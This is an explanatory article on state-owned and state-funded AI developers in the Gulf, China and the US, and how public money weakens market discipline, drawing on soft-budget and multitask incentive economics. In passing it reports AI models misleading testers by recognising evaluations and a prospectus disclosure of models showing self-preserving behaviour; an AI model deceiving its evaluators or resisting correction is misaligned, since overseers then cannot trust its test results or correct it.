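# State-funded and state-owned AI developers and their insulation from commercial competition

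## What state developers are and what market discipline is supposed to do

Most of the AI models that people use come from commercial labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which depend on customers and private investors. A smaller number come from state developers, which are organisations that train or commission AI models and are owned, controlled or mainly funded by a government or its investment fund. According to a common argument, commercially useful AI must already be largely aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend, because customers abandon models that disobey, invent facts or cause harm. If that is right, a developer that does not need customers lacks one of the main pressures keeping AI under control. Others argue that a developer that does not need to pursue revenue has time to be careful.

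### The argument from commercial usefulness

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A commercial lab earns money only from people who choose its model and keep paying for it.
2. Those people stop paying if the model ignores instructions, invents facts or causes harm.
3. A lab that loses its customers loses the money it needs to train its next model. **(This premise fails when nobody has to buy the model.)**
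4. So the labs that last are the ones that find and fix such faults.
5. So the models that stay in wide use are largely aligned.

Market discipline is the pressure on a developer from customers who can leave, investors who can withdraw and courts that can award damages. Insulation is the degree to which a developer survives and earns rewards regardless of that pressure. Premise 2 may hold for a state developer too, because people who dislike a free government model can still stop using it. Premise 3 does not hold, because a ministry or a fund pays for the next model.

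The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* optimistically predicts that market forces will be the main thing keeping people in control of AI. It argues that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Its best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded faster, had worse safety results, lost its licence and was on course to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

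Those cases do link safety with success, but a regulator did much of the damage to Cruise. The essay credits the threat of losing a licence and argues that regulation should reinforce the market. So self-driving cars are better evidence for markets backed by a regulator than for customers acting alone. Tesla also deployed aggressively, and when the essay appeared, the company faced lawsuits but had not yet clearly suffered for it.

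The way companies train models is a second piece of evidence. Nearly all the major developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this imperfect alignment technique as a sign that safer methods can also be competitive. It compares them to solar and wind power, which are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. But the essay attributes that fall in price to deliberate research and policy support as well as to scale, so the comparison is consistent with a large role for public money.

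Even for commercial labs, the jump from step 4 to step 5 is doubtful. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, another forum essay, distinguishes two goals. Product alignment means AI that in practice does roughly what people ask. Superintelligence alignment means knowing how to build a system that would remain safe after it became far more capable than any person. Companies pursue product alignment because experiments give quick results and each improvement makes the product more useful straight away. According to the essay, success with today's products may not carry over, because a very capable system may know that researchers are testing it and feed them misleading results. One reader replied that there is little evidence that current methods will fail to carry over. The value of market discipline depends heavily on whether they do.

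A comment under *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that systems with aims of their own could be very profitable, but only while their owners could contain them. The comment compares them to slaves, whose labour enriched their masters even though they did not share their masters' goals. On this view, a healthy profit shows that a system is under control today, but not much about what it would do if the controls failed.

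### Harms that customers do not punish

Customers react to what happens to them and to what they can notice. A fraudster whose model writes convincing emails is satisfied with the product, and the victim of the fraud is not a customer. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives older examples of the same problem from American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Companies there competed by cutting safety because workers, passengers and the public bore the consequences. They stopped competing this way when regulation made them bear the consequences themselves.

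Courts can close part of this gap by making developers pay the people they harm, but a developer can only pay what it has. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* uses the example of guns. A person on a shooting spree quickly owes far more than they own, so the essay would make the manufacturer or seller responsible for most of the rest. But a manufacturer can also owe more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $100 million because it cannot lose more than its whole value. In this example, market discipline gives the lab only a hundredth of the incentive for caution that the risk warrants.

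Rare catastrophes are a further problem for market discipline because customers judge by experience, and they have no experience of a disaster that has not happened yet. A company might also be so large that its bankruptcy comes too late to help anyone, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists among the reasons its optimism could fail. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that safety and profit are compatible but concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems.

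Customers also cannot see some faults. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers argue for years about whether a social media feed has harmed its users. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect, and others will resemble feeds. Developers hold much of the evidence that could settle such cases, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that the firms best able to monitor deployed systems have economic and reputational reasons to play down what they find.

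Market discipline is weak in all these areas, so a state developer gives up little by losing it. A state developer may even have a reason for caution that a company lacks, because a company can leave the public to bear the harm from an accident, while a government has to deal with accidents in its own territory. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses this point, with nuclear power as its example, to argue that countries have no straightforward reason to race each other to adopt unsafe AI, though it excludes military AI from the argument. The reasoning is also weaker when a state developer publishes a model for anyone in the world to download, since many of the resulting accidents would then happen abroad.

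### Four ties to a government

A developer can depend on a government through ownership, funding, the appointment of its leaders or guaranteed purchases. Each tie can exist without the others.

Ownership means that the state or one of its funds holds shares. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes how China's national and local governments have become major venture capital investors in AI start-ups and keep stakes in them. A state can also provide funding without holding shares, as with Canada's AI research institutes, which run on both public and private resources. The power to appoint leaders matters because the state can keep it after selling its shares, and can use it to put the same people on both sides of a decision. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), members of the ruling families invest privately in AI and also head government agencies that can steer its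 regulation.

Guaranteed government purchases are the easiest state tie to overlook because the developer may look like any other private company. India, for example, runs a competition for AI tools that solve public problems. Winners keep their intellectual property and receive up to 10 million rupees, and in return the government can deploy the finished product for four years. A contract like this does not make a commercial lab a state developer, but a company that earned most of its income from such contracts would be one, regardless of who owned it.

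### A test of insulation

The four ties show how a government can reach a developer. They do not show how far the developer can ignore everyone else, and for that four other questions are more useful:

- Who covers its losses?
- Who can close it?
- Can its users leave, and does it lose anything when they do?
- Can the people it harms sue?

The table applies them to the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and OpenAI.

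| Developer | Who covers losses | Who can close it | Can users leave, and at what cost to the developer | Can harmed people sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Foundation Models | Abu Dhabi's government, through the university | The same government | Yes; the models are free, so no sales are lost | Uncertain; the licence disclaims liability, and foreign courts may grant state immunity |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Mainly national and city authorities | The same authorities | Yes; most of its models are free | On paper, in courts under Communist Party leadership |
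| Argonne | Congress, through the Department of Energy | Congress and the department | Yes; its budget does not come from users | In part; immunity rules block some claims |
| OpenAI | Investors, while they are willing | Its board, or investors and creditors who stop paying | Yes, and their payments go with them | Yes |

Users can leave all four developers. What differs is whether anyone at the developer has to care. OpenAI's row also shows that insulation is a matter of degree, since patient investors can carry a company through years of losses much as a ministry can. (Economists call the expectation of such a rescue a soft budget constraint.)

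A government that can close a developer exerts discipline on it, but often for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. After the 2024 election, for example, the United Kingdom's new government cut funding for public AI computing projects and later showed interest in expanding the country's AI capabilities again, and neither change required complaints from users.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a formal version of how a government might decide what to spend. Their imagined planner chooses policies to maximise

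W = αS + (1 − α)G − λP

Here S is national control over data, computing power, models and norms, G is the benefit of openness to other countries, and P is the risk that openness brings. The weight α sets how much control matters relative to openness, and λ sets how much the planner fears the risk. The formula includes neither sales nor harm to users. The closest it comes to alignment is the "norms" part of S, which covers local languages, values and cultural priorities.

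The planner keeps spending on models until the last dollar's contribution to W equals μ, the value of that dollar elsewhere in the public budget. Under the paper's assumption of diminishing returns, direct spending on models works out as

x = (1/a) · ln(αwa/μ)

where w is the weight on controlling models and a measures how much capability each dollar buys. When μ falls, x rises. Singh and Sengupta conclude that Saudi Arabia and the UAE face lower effective fiscal constraints, which in this model means a low μ. A rich state can therefore go on funding a model after the returns have become small, and be acting quite sensibly by its own lights. The formula is a sketch of a planner's reasoning and not a measurement of any real one, but it does put premise 3's failure in precise terms: customers could all leave and x would stay the same.

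### Four ways governments build AI

Sitaraman and Parek of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, use "public AI" for any government effort to develop chips, cloud computing, models or applications. They sort these efforts into four approaches.

In *outsourced provision*, a government obtains AI from private firms. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource gives researchers computing power from Amazon's cloud business and access to models that OpenAI and Anthropic have donated. This approach is fast, but it leaves the government dependent on its suppliers and less able to judge what they supply. In *networked collaboration*, a government funds universities, research institutes and non-profits that largely run themselves, as in Canada or in New York State's Empire AI. Such networks can do research with no clear route to profit, as long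 as political support lasts.

In *state-corporate fusion*, the state acts inside the private sector through investment funds and state-owned companies. China and the UAE are the main examples. This gives leaders direct influence over development but makes public benefit hard to tell apart from private gain. With *public options*, a government builds and runs AI itself alongside private products. Sitaraman and Parek's examples include Japan's ABCI computing system, the UAE's Falcon models and AuroraGPT, a US model for scientific research. Public options have no shareholders to satisfy, but they need steady spending and skilled public staff.

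The classification sorts programmes, so one country can appear several times, as the UAE does. Its categories correspond only loosely to how insulated a programme is from competition. Outsourced provision mostly involves commercial labs, because suppliers remain exposed to pressure from their other customers. Public options are in theory the most insulated, because a public budget covers their costs from the start. Insulation is hard to judge in fusion, where a company can compete in earnest for paying customers while a state fund is available to cover its losses.

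### How capable state developers are

State developers were well behind the strongest commercial models in late 2026. K2 Horizon, which the Institute of Foundation Models released in September, is a good test case. MBZUAI (2026) presented the release as proof of the UAE's leadership in "frontier-grade" AI from national institutions. The family has six models, and anyone can download their code, training data and parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and MBZUAI built it to compete with the leading open-weight models, whose parameters are also available to download and run.

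In late October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 375B A23B 31 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and office work (*Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). The median for open-weight models of similar size was 18. On version 4.3 of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53. The page lists K2 Horizon's price as zero, against a median of $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for comparable models, so the 22-point gap with the leaders did not reduce the institute's sales at that price.

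The comparison is close but not exact. Raschka (2026), who tracks these scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that a model's score can change between index versions even if the model has not changed. K2 Horizon's figure dates from when version 4.3.2 was in use, just before the larger change to version 5.0.

K2 Horizon trails the top models only partly because it is open-weight. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. K2 Horizon also trails the leading open-weight models, including the Chinese models GLM-5.3 Flash (which scored 42), Qwen3.8 (40) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (36). Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones since 2023, but most of the strong Chinese models come from private companies. Zhipu, which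 develops the GLM models, is a borderline case because Chinese local governments have invested in it. Counting it as a state developer would cut the gap between state developers and the leaders from 22 points to 11 or less.

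## How public money changes what a developer is rewarded for

The idea of a soft budget constraint comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied socialist economies around 1980. State enterprises there could not go bankrupt, because the state covered their losses. Their managers knew this and gave little attention to profit, so inefficient enterprises multiplied. Under a hard budget constraint, an organisation that runs out of money closes.

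Most explanations of soft budgets are political, such as governments rescuing enterprises to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that even a funder that cares only about money will often rescue a weak project, because a rescue is the cheapest option it has left.

### Why funders rescue weak projects

In their model, a manager asks a funder for 1 unit of money. A good project finishes after one period and returns, say, 1.5. A weak project has returned nothing by then and needs another unit to finish, when it returns 1.3. The manager knows from the start which kind of project it is, but the funder finds out only after spending the first unit.

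If the funder stops a weak project after spending 1 unit, it loses that unit. If it continues, it spends another 1 and gets back 1.3, which reduces the total loss to 0.7. The funder would have done better never to start, but the first unit is already spent, so it keeps funding the project.

In the model, managers gain from a project that finishes and lose from one that the funder stops, so a believable threat to stop would deter them from proposing weak projects. A funder with money to spare cannot make that threat believable, because managers can work out in advance that it will do better by continuing to pay. It therefore attracts weak projects.

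The funder may tolerate this indefinitely. With these numbers, it gains 0.5 on each good project and loses 0.7 on each weak one, so it breaks even if about 58% of its projects are good. A ministry that does not have to break even can accept a lower share.

Dividing the money among several funders can solve the problem. Suppose the original funder has only 1 unit and must ask someone else for the next. Part of the expected return of 1.3 came from the original funder's close supervision of the project. That funder now has to share the proceeds, so it supervises less, and the newcomer cannot see how much it supervised. If the expected return falls to 0.9, nobody will put in another 1. The weak project closes, and managers with similar projects stop applying. Private investors in this model are stricter than the state because no single one of them can easily afford a rescue, not because they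 are wiser.

A funder with wider goals than profit is even more willing to finish a losing project. Suppose that finishing a project costs 1 and returns 0.8. A bank would stop, but a ministry that values the project's jobs and prestige at 0.4 would count a total benefit of 1.2 and pay. Dewatripont and Maskin make this point about benefits to the manager, and national prestige would have the same effect.

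Much of this account applies to training a large AI model. Developers spend most of the money before anyone knows how good the model will be, and if it disappoints, they can usually argue that one more training run would fix it. The assumption that managers lose when a project is cancelled fits less well, because a researcher who has spent a year training a large model has experience that other labs will pay for, even if the model failed. If managers gain even from cancelled projects, the threat of cancellation deters nobody from proposing weak ones, and private money attracts weak projects just as public money does.

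### What patient funders make possible

Dewatripont and Maskin also argue for large, patient funders. They add a slow but excellent project, which takes two periods and might return 3. After one period it looks exactly like a weak project. Small funders expect it to be weak and refuse to continue, so capable managers choose the quick project, which gains 0.5, over the slow one, which would gain 1. Large funders can pay for both periods. If enough managers are capable and the slow projects are good enough, everyone does at least as well as before, even after funders pay for some weak projects. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long relationships with banks, seemed less focused on quick returns than British and American ones.

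Some safety research is slow in this way. A team trying to find out why an AI model misleads its testers may have nothing to show after a year, even if it is making progress. A government patient enough to keep funding that team will probably also fund one that is getting nowhere, because it cannot tell them apart. The best theoretical argument for doing safety work at state developers is that they can wait for results, and it comes from the same economic model as the argument that they waste money.

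### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Patience helps only if the developer spends the time on something worthwhile, and that depends on what its funder rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied people who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers might also cheat, and in 1989 a school in South Carolina caught one giving pupils the answers.

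A version with two tasks shows why the problem is hard to avoid. A developer puts effort t₁ into raising its model's scores and t₂ into safety. Its funder pays a fixed amount F plus a bonus for measured results on each task, at rates b₁ and b₂. The arrangement is worth this much to the developer:

F + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(b₁²v₁ + b₂²v₂)

C is the cost of effort, which depends only on the total amount. The last term is the cost of uncertainty, where r measures how much the developer dislikes risk and v₁ and v₂ measure how much luck affects each result.

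Moving an hour from safety to scores changes the developer's payoff by b₁ − b₂. If scores pay even slightly better, all the effort that responds to bonuses goes into scores. The funder therefore has to reward both tasks equally to keep both going. But luck has a large effect on safety results, since a careless lab can easily have a year without an accident. A large b₂ would make the developer's budget depend heavily on luck, so b₂ has to be small, and b₁ has to match it. In the extreme case both are zero, and the best contract is a fixed payment. This works only if people will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus.

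Model scores are among the easiest things to measure in AI. They appear within days of a release, and a minister can compare them without technical help. A funder that ties its money to rankings should therefore expect less safety work, even if the developer's staff act in good faith and don't game the tests. Commercial labs have the same problem, because revenue is also easy to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a fixed salary. An AI developer could do this by giving its safety team a budget that does not depend on scores or sales. An employer can also restrict what people do when it cannot measure how well they do it. For example, an AI developer might forbid a release until testers have finished. Any developer can use either remedy. A ministry that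 pays a fixed budget and sets no target for rankings already comes close to the fixed payment in the model, but it loses that advantage if it starts demanding a place in the top ten.

### What governments and customers can reward

A government that funds a developer can reward launches, rankings, jobs, ability in local languages and control over supply. Launches and rankings are the easiest to reward because a launch has a date and a ranking is a number. Jobs are also easy to count, but rewarding them favours a large organisation over a good one and makes closing the developer more painful.

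Local-language ability is closer to what a customer would want, because people who speak the language can tell whether the model works. But a model that writes excellent Arabic or Hindi can still give dangerous advice. Control over supply means having models and computers that a foreign company or government cannot switch off. It gives a state a reason to keep funding a national model even when better foreign models are available. This is sensible insurance, but it also protects a weak developer from comparison with those models.

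All five rewards can stay the same when a model harms someone, unless the harm becomes public and embarrasses the government.

Paying customers do better on this point, but it depends on who they are. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) divide the market into companies, governments, consumers and developers' internal use. They expect companies and governments to be the more cautious buyers. Consumers often cannot judge the risks, which may fall on other people. Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see.

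Commercial labs now earn much of their money from cautious buyers. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use its models, so a customer can cut its spending sharply without cancelling a contract. OpenAI also earns most of its money from businesses, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). These buyers have good reasons to demand a model that does not delete their files or leak their data, but much less reason to care about harm to outsiders.

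A government can be strict when it buys AI models and still be lenient with the developers it funds. Civil servants who use a model every day notice its faults, and Gertz and Kilcrease want governments to use their purchases to demand safer products. But a ministry that funds a national model without using it learns little about its faults, and a ministry that has to use the model cannot threaten to switch to another one.

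### How quickly the money can stop

Commercial labs also depend on others to cover their losses. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from its operations in one quarter of 2026, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) projects that OpenAI will use up another $40 billion in 2027. Few ministries could lose money on that scale. A soft budget constraint therefore has to mean more than having someone else cover the losses, since by that definition OpenAI would have one of the softest budgets in the industry.

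The constraint depends on what funders will do next, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's funders became reluctant. Landymore reports that the company set out in September to raise $30 billion, cut its target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in early December. Investors complained about how fast it was spending and how little they could see of its finances. OpenAI had also given them a forecast of $50 billion in annualised revenue, nearly $20 billion less than its forecast a month earlier. At a spending rate of $45 billion a year, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

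This looks much like the newcomer in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, who refuses to fund a project because it is hard to judge from outside. But investors were also turning away from AI companies in general, so the case does not cleanly test the model. Many worried that the industry's spending, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for the year, was not earning returns quickly enough.

Anthropic had an easier time. In early November, potential investors doubted that it could sell its shares to the public that month, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). Two weeks later it raised $93.5 billion, the largest such sale on record. The shares were trading about 10% lower the next day, and many other companies had postponed their own listings until 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality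 check for AI trade* (2026). So even in a bad market, investors were choosing between labs rather than refusing to fund any of them.

A company also keeps the money it has already raised if its share price falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion. It also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Investors who dislike its decisions can sell their shares but will find it hard to replace its leaders, because the founders hold a special share that Mowshowitz expects to keep them largely in charge. Index funds, which buy shares without judging the company, could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate that Reuters cites.

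Anthropic's suppliers soften its budget further. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to buy about $114.5 billion of computing power from Google. Amazon is in a similar position. If Anthropic were close to failing, both companies would risk losing an investment and a very large customer, so they would have a strong reason to pay for a rescue. They could also afford one, which is the condition under which Dewatripont and Maskin expect private budgets to become soft. Gertz and Kilcrease add that a dominant AI company could become so big that a government would not let it fail.

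The same contracts make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Almazora puts the company's computing commitments at more than $500 billion, most of which it cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts them at about $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $50 billion to $80 billion a year. If revenue stopped completely, the $131 billion would cover those bills for roughly one and a half to two and a half years. That is easily enough to get through a bad quarter, but not enough to stop selling for several years while researchers solve a safety problem.

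The table compares how quickly each source of money can dry up.

| Source of money | When it can stop | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who pay by use | The same day | The trouble of switching to another model |
| Public shareholders | They can sell any day | The company keeps the cash it has already raised |
| Private investors | At the next funding round | Money they have already put in |
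| Suppliers that also invest | When they refuse more credit or investment | They would lose a customer as well |
| A ministry | Usually at the next budget or change of government | Jobs, prestige and fear of foreign dependence |
| A sovereign wealth fund | Whenever its leaders decide | Large reserves and few outside critics |

Commercial and state funding differ more in how many people must keep agreeing to provide the money than in how large a loss they will accept. OpenAI has to persuade new investors every few months while thousands of customers decide separately whether to stay, whereas a state developer may have to persuade one ministry once a year. Small corrections are therefore less likely for the state developer, but a single decision can end all its funding at once, as British researchers found when a new government cut their computing projects.

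Quick funding decisions help safety only if funders take safety into account. In autumn 2026 investors worried mostly about returns, politics and data centres. But the listing forced Anthropic to tell them that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors" and that AI-assisted research might advance capabilities faster than the company could make them safe. Almazora quotes an investment strategist who warned that safety incidents could delay products and bring more regulation. Shareholders therefore have the information and a financial reason to use it, but there is little sign yet that it affects the share price much.

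### Predictions that evidence could disprove

If this reasoning is right, a state developer's release dates will depend less on what competitors do than a commercial lab's, and it will spend longer testing each model. Commercial labs will often release models soon after a rival does, and will shorten their testing when a rival gets ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research. The prediction would be wrong if state developers hurried just as much to release models in time for summits, national celebrations or ministers' deadlines.

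State developers are also likely to be slower to correct failures. They will probably take longer to release a fix after someone publicly reports a fault, and keep funding unsuccessful models for longer after users have left. The gap between state and commercial developers should be widest for faults that paying customers notice, such as invented facts or broken code. It should be small or absent for harms to outsiders, because customers do not punish commercial developers much for those. If state developers were equally slow to fix both kinds of problem, the cause would more likely be bureaucracy or a shortage of engineers than the lack of customers.

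If the multitask argument is right, state developers with a fixed budget and no target for rankings should do more safety testing than those that have to show a high score. The two groups should differ little if ownership is what matters.

Two things could make these comparisons misleading. Commercial models have far more users, who find faults sooner, so a fair comparison has to measure time from when someone reports the fault, not from the model's release. The most capable commercial models also need more safety testing than weaker state models, so a state developer may test less because its models need less testing.

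## The Gulf developers TII, G42 and HUMAIN

Three AI developers in the Gulf depend on rulers or on funds rulers control. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is a research institute with a government budget. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is a company with state and American shareholders. HUMAIN, in Riyadh, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and its state oil company. Losing users would do little harm to any of them. But all three want American chips, and G42 has accepted more outside control to get them than its customers are likely to demand.

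### From ruler to model in Abu Dhabi

TII has the shortest chain of command of the three. Abu Dhabi's government set up the Advanced Technology Research Council in 2020 to direct the emirate's research, and TII is the council's laboratory. Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary general, also advises Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. TII makes the Falcon models and gives most of them away, while a separate company, AI71, sells products built on them.

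Training Falcon 180B, the largest of TII's Falcon models, took about 7 million hours of chip time in 2023. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $14 million, which a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in its investment funds could easily afford to lose. TII's later models have been smaller and run on cheaper hardware.

G42 has more owners. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* lists Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund worth $385 billion. Mubadala got its stake by giving G42 two of its businesses, Injazat and Khazna Data Centres, according to Gulf News.

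G42 is more closely tied to the government than a commercial company with a state investor would be, though its shareholders alone might not show it. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. He can raise G42's supply problems as a matter of national security, something few chairs of commercial labs can do. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began. In July 2026 the United States made it much easier for the UAE to buy advanced chips, and G42 was one of two Emirati companies named as beneficiaries.

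G42 also works closely with MBZUAI, the state-funded university behind K2 Horizon, and their leadership overlaps. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, has chaired the university's board of trustees, and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has sat on it. G42 and MBZUAI produced the Arabic model Jais with the American chip company Cerebras. They later produced K2 Think, whose test scores other researchers disputed.

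The table lists the main models from the three developers and MBZUAI.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | TII | May 2023 | 40 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Jais | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras | August 2023 | 13 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Falcon-H1 | TII | May 2025 | Up to 34 billion | Trained from scratch |
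| ALLaM 34B | HUMAIN | August 2025 | 34 billion | Earlier work by a Saudi state agency |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen, from China's Alibaba |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | September 2026 | Up to 375 billion | Trained from scratch |
| humain-m3 | HUMAIN | September 2026 | 428 billion | M3, from China's MiniMax |

It is much easier to find out how large these models are than how many people use them. Anyone can download most of the Abu Dhabi models, but a download does not show how long someone used the model. OpenAI is G42's best-known customer, but it wants the company's data centres, not its models. MiniMax, by contrast, claims more than 300 million individual users and over two million business customers and developers, according to Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*.

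### HUMAIN's first eighteen months

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a Saudi sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, launched HUMAIN in May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh on a state visit. Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN's board, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026). He also chairs PIF, so a HUMAIN manager who wanted to abandon a weak project would report to the same person as the fund that paid for it.

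HUMAIN took over ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, had developed. In August 2025 HUMAIN released ALLaM 34B through an app, HUMAIN Chat, first in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN (2025) credited a team of more than 120 AI specialists, with help from over 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators. It described the model as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world and said that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had verified this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cohere also works with HUMAIN on Arabic models, so it was not entirely disinterested.

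In the announcement, HUMAIN asked every Saudi citizen to use the app, saying that language models become smarter the more people use them. Use improves a model only if the developer collects complaints and acts on them. The request suggests that HUMAIN knew it was short of the feedback that a commercial lab gets from its customers.

In October 2025 PIF and the oil company Saudi Aramco agreed to combine their AI programmes inside HUMAIN, according to Zawya's *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake*. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* reports that Aramco's contribution was to include its subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, published on 1 November 2026, reports that the deal closed a year after the agreement. Aramco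 received 49% for about $2.6 billion in cash plus AI and digital assets, and PIF kept 51%. The cash alone would value all of HUMAIN at about $5.3 billion, and including Aramco's assets would raise that figure.

Aramco, as a second large shareholder, is unlikely to harden HUMAIN's budget the way a sceptical outsider does in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, because it is hardly an outsider. The Saudi state and PIF together own more than 95% of Aramco, and PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, became its chair in 2019. The merger also removed a possible domestic rival, since Aramco had been developing its own AI.

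Aramco could still put useful pressure on HUMAIN as a customer. Arab News reports that Aramco expects to run AI across its industrial operations on HUMAIN's infrastructure, and it would have good reason to complain if the software failed in a refinery. But switching providers would be awkward because it would reduce the value of Aramco's own 49% stake.

### Would a share listing change much?

HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*, reports that in September 2026 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, was assembling a team for the sale, and that he had earlier said he aimed to list in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. HUMAIN had not set a date or size for the sale, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

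The reason for the listing is evidence that Gulf budgets have limits. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has explicitly asked the companies it owns to take less of its money, and called the listing "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". HUMAIN's plans are too large for one patient owner to fund casually. In September its target was 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, and by November Arab News put the figure at 3 gigawatts. In early 2026, all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of less than half a gigawatt.

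A stock market listing would make HUMAIN disclose more. It would have to publish audited accounts, and if it listed in New York, it would also have to describe its business risks to investors, who could sue if it misled them. Anthropic had to include its models' behaviour among such risks. HUMAIN has published little of this kind so far, so even a cautious list of risks would be an improvement.

HUMAIN could sell shares without ending state control. If it issued new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company, PIF's stake would fall from 51% to 40.8% and Aramco's from 49% to 39.2%. Together they would still hold 80%, and they would keep a joint majority as long as other investors held less than half of the company. A share sale in Presight, G42's listed data-analysis subsidiary, suggests that Gulf owners prefer to sell small stakes. Varghese, in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to sell $100 million stake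 in Presight AI*, reports that G42 sold 2% and kept about 68.5%. Aramco has had public shareholders since 2019, and the Saudi state still firmly controls it.

Outside shareholders in HUMAIN could therefore sell their shares but not replace the management, which is also largely true at Anthropic. If investors lost confidence in Anthropic, however, it would have to find others or rely on revenue from customers. At HUMAIN, PIF and Aramco could put in more money, and everyone would know they could.

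Alvarez & Marsal estimates that building about half of Saudi Arabia's announced data centres by 2030 would take up to $42 billion, of which $32 billion would be debt. Lenders may be stricter than shareholders, because they expect interest on fixed dates whatever the national strategy. But if they assume that PIF would never let HUMAIN default, they will lend without much scrutiny, and HUMAIN's budget constraint will be soft again.

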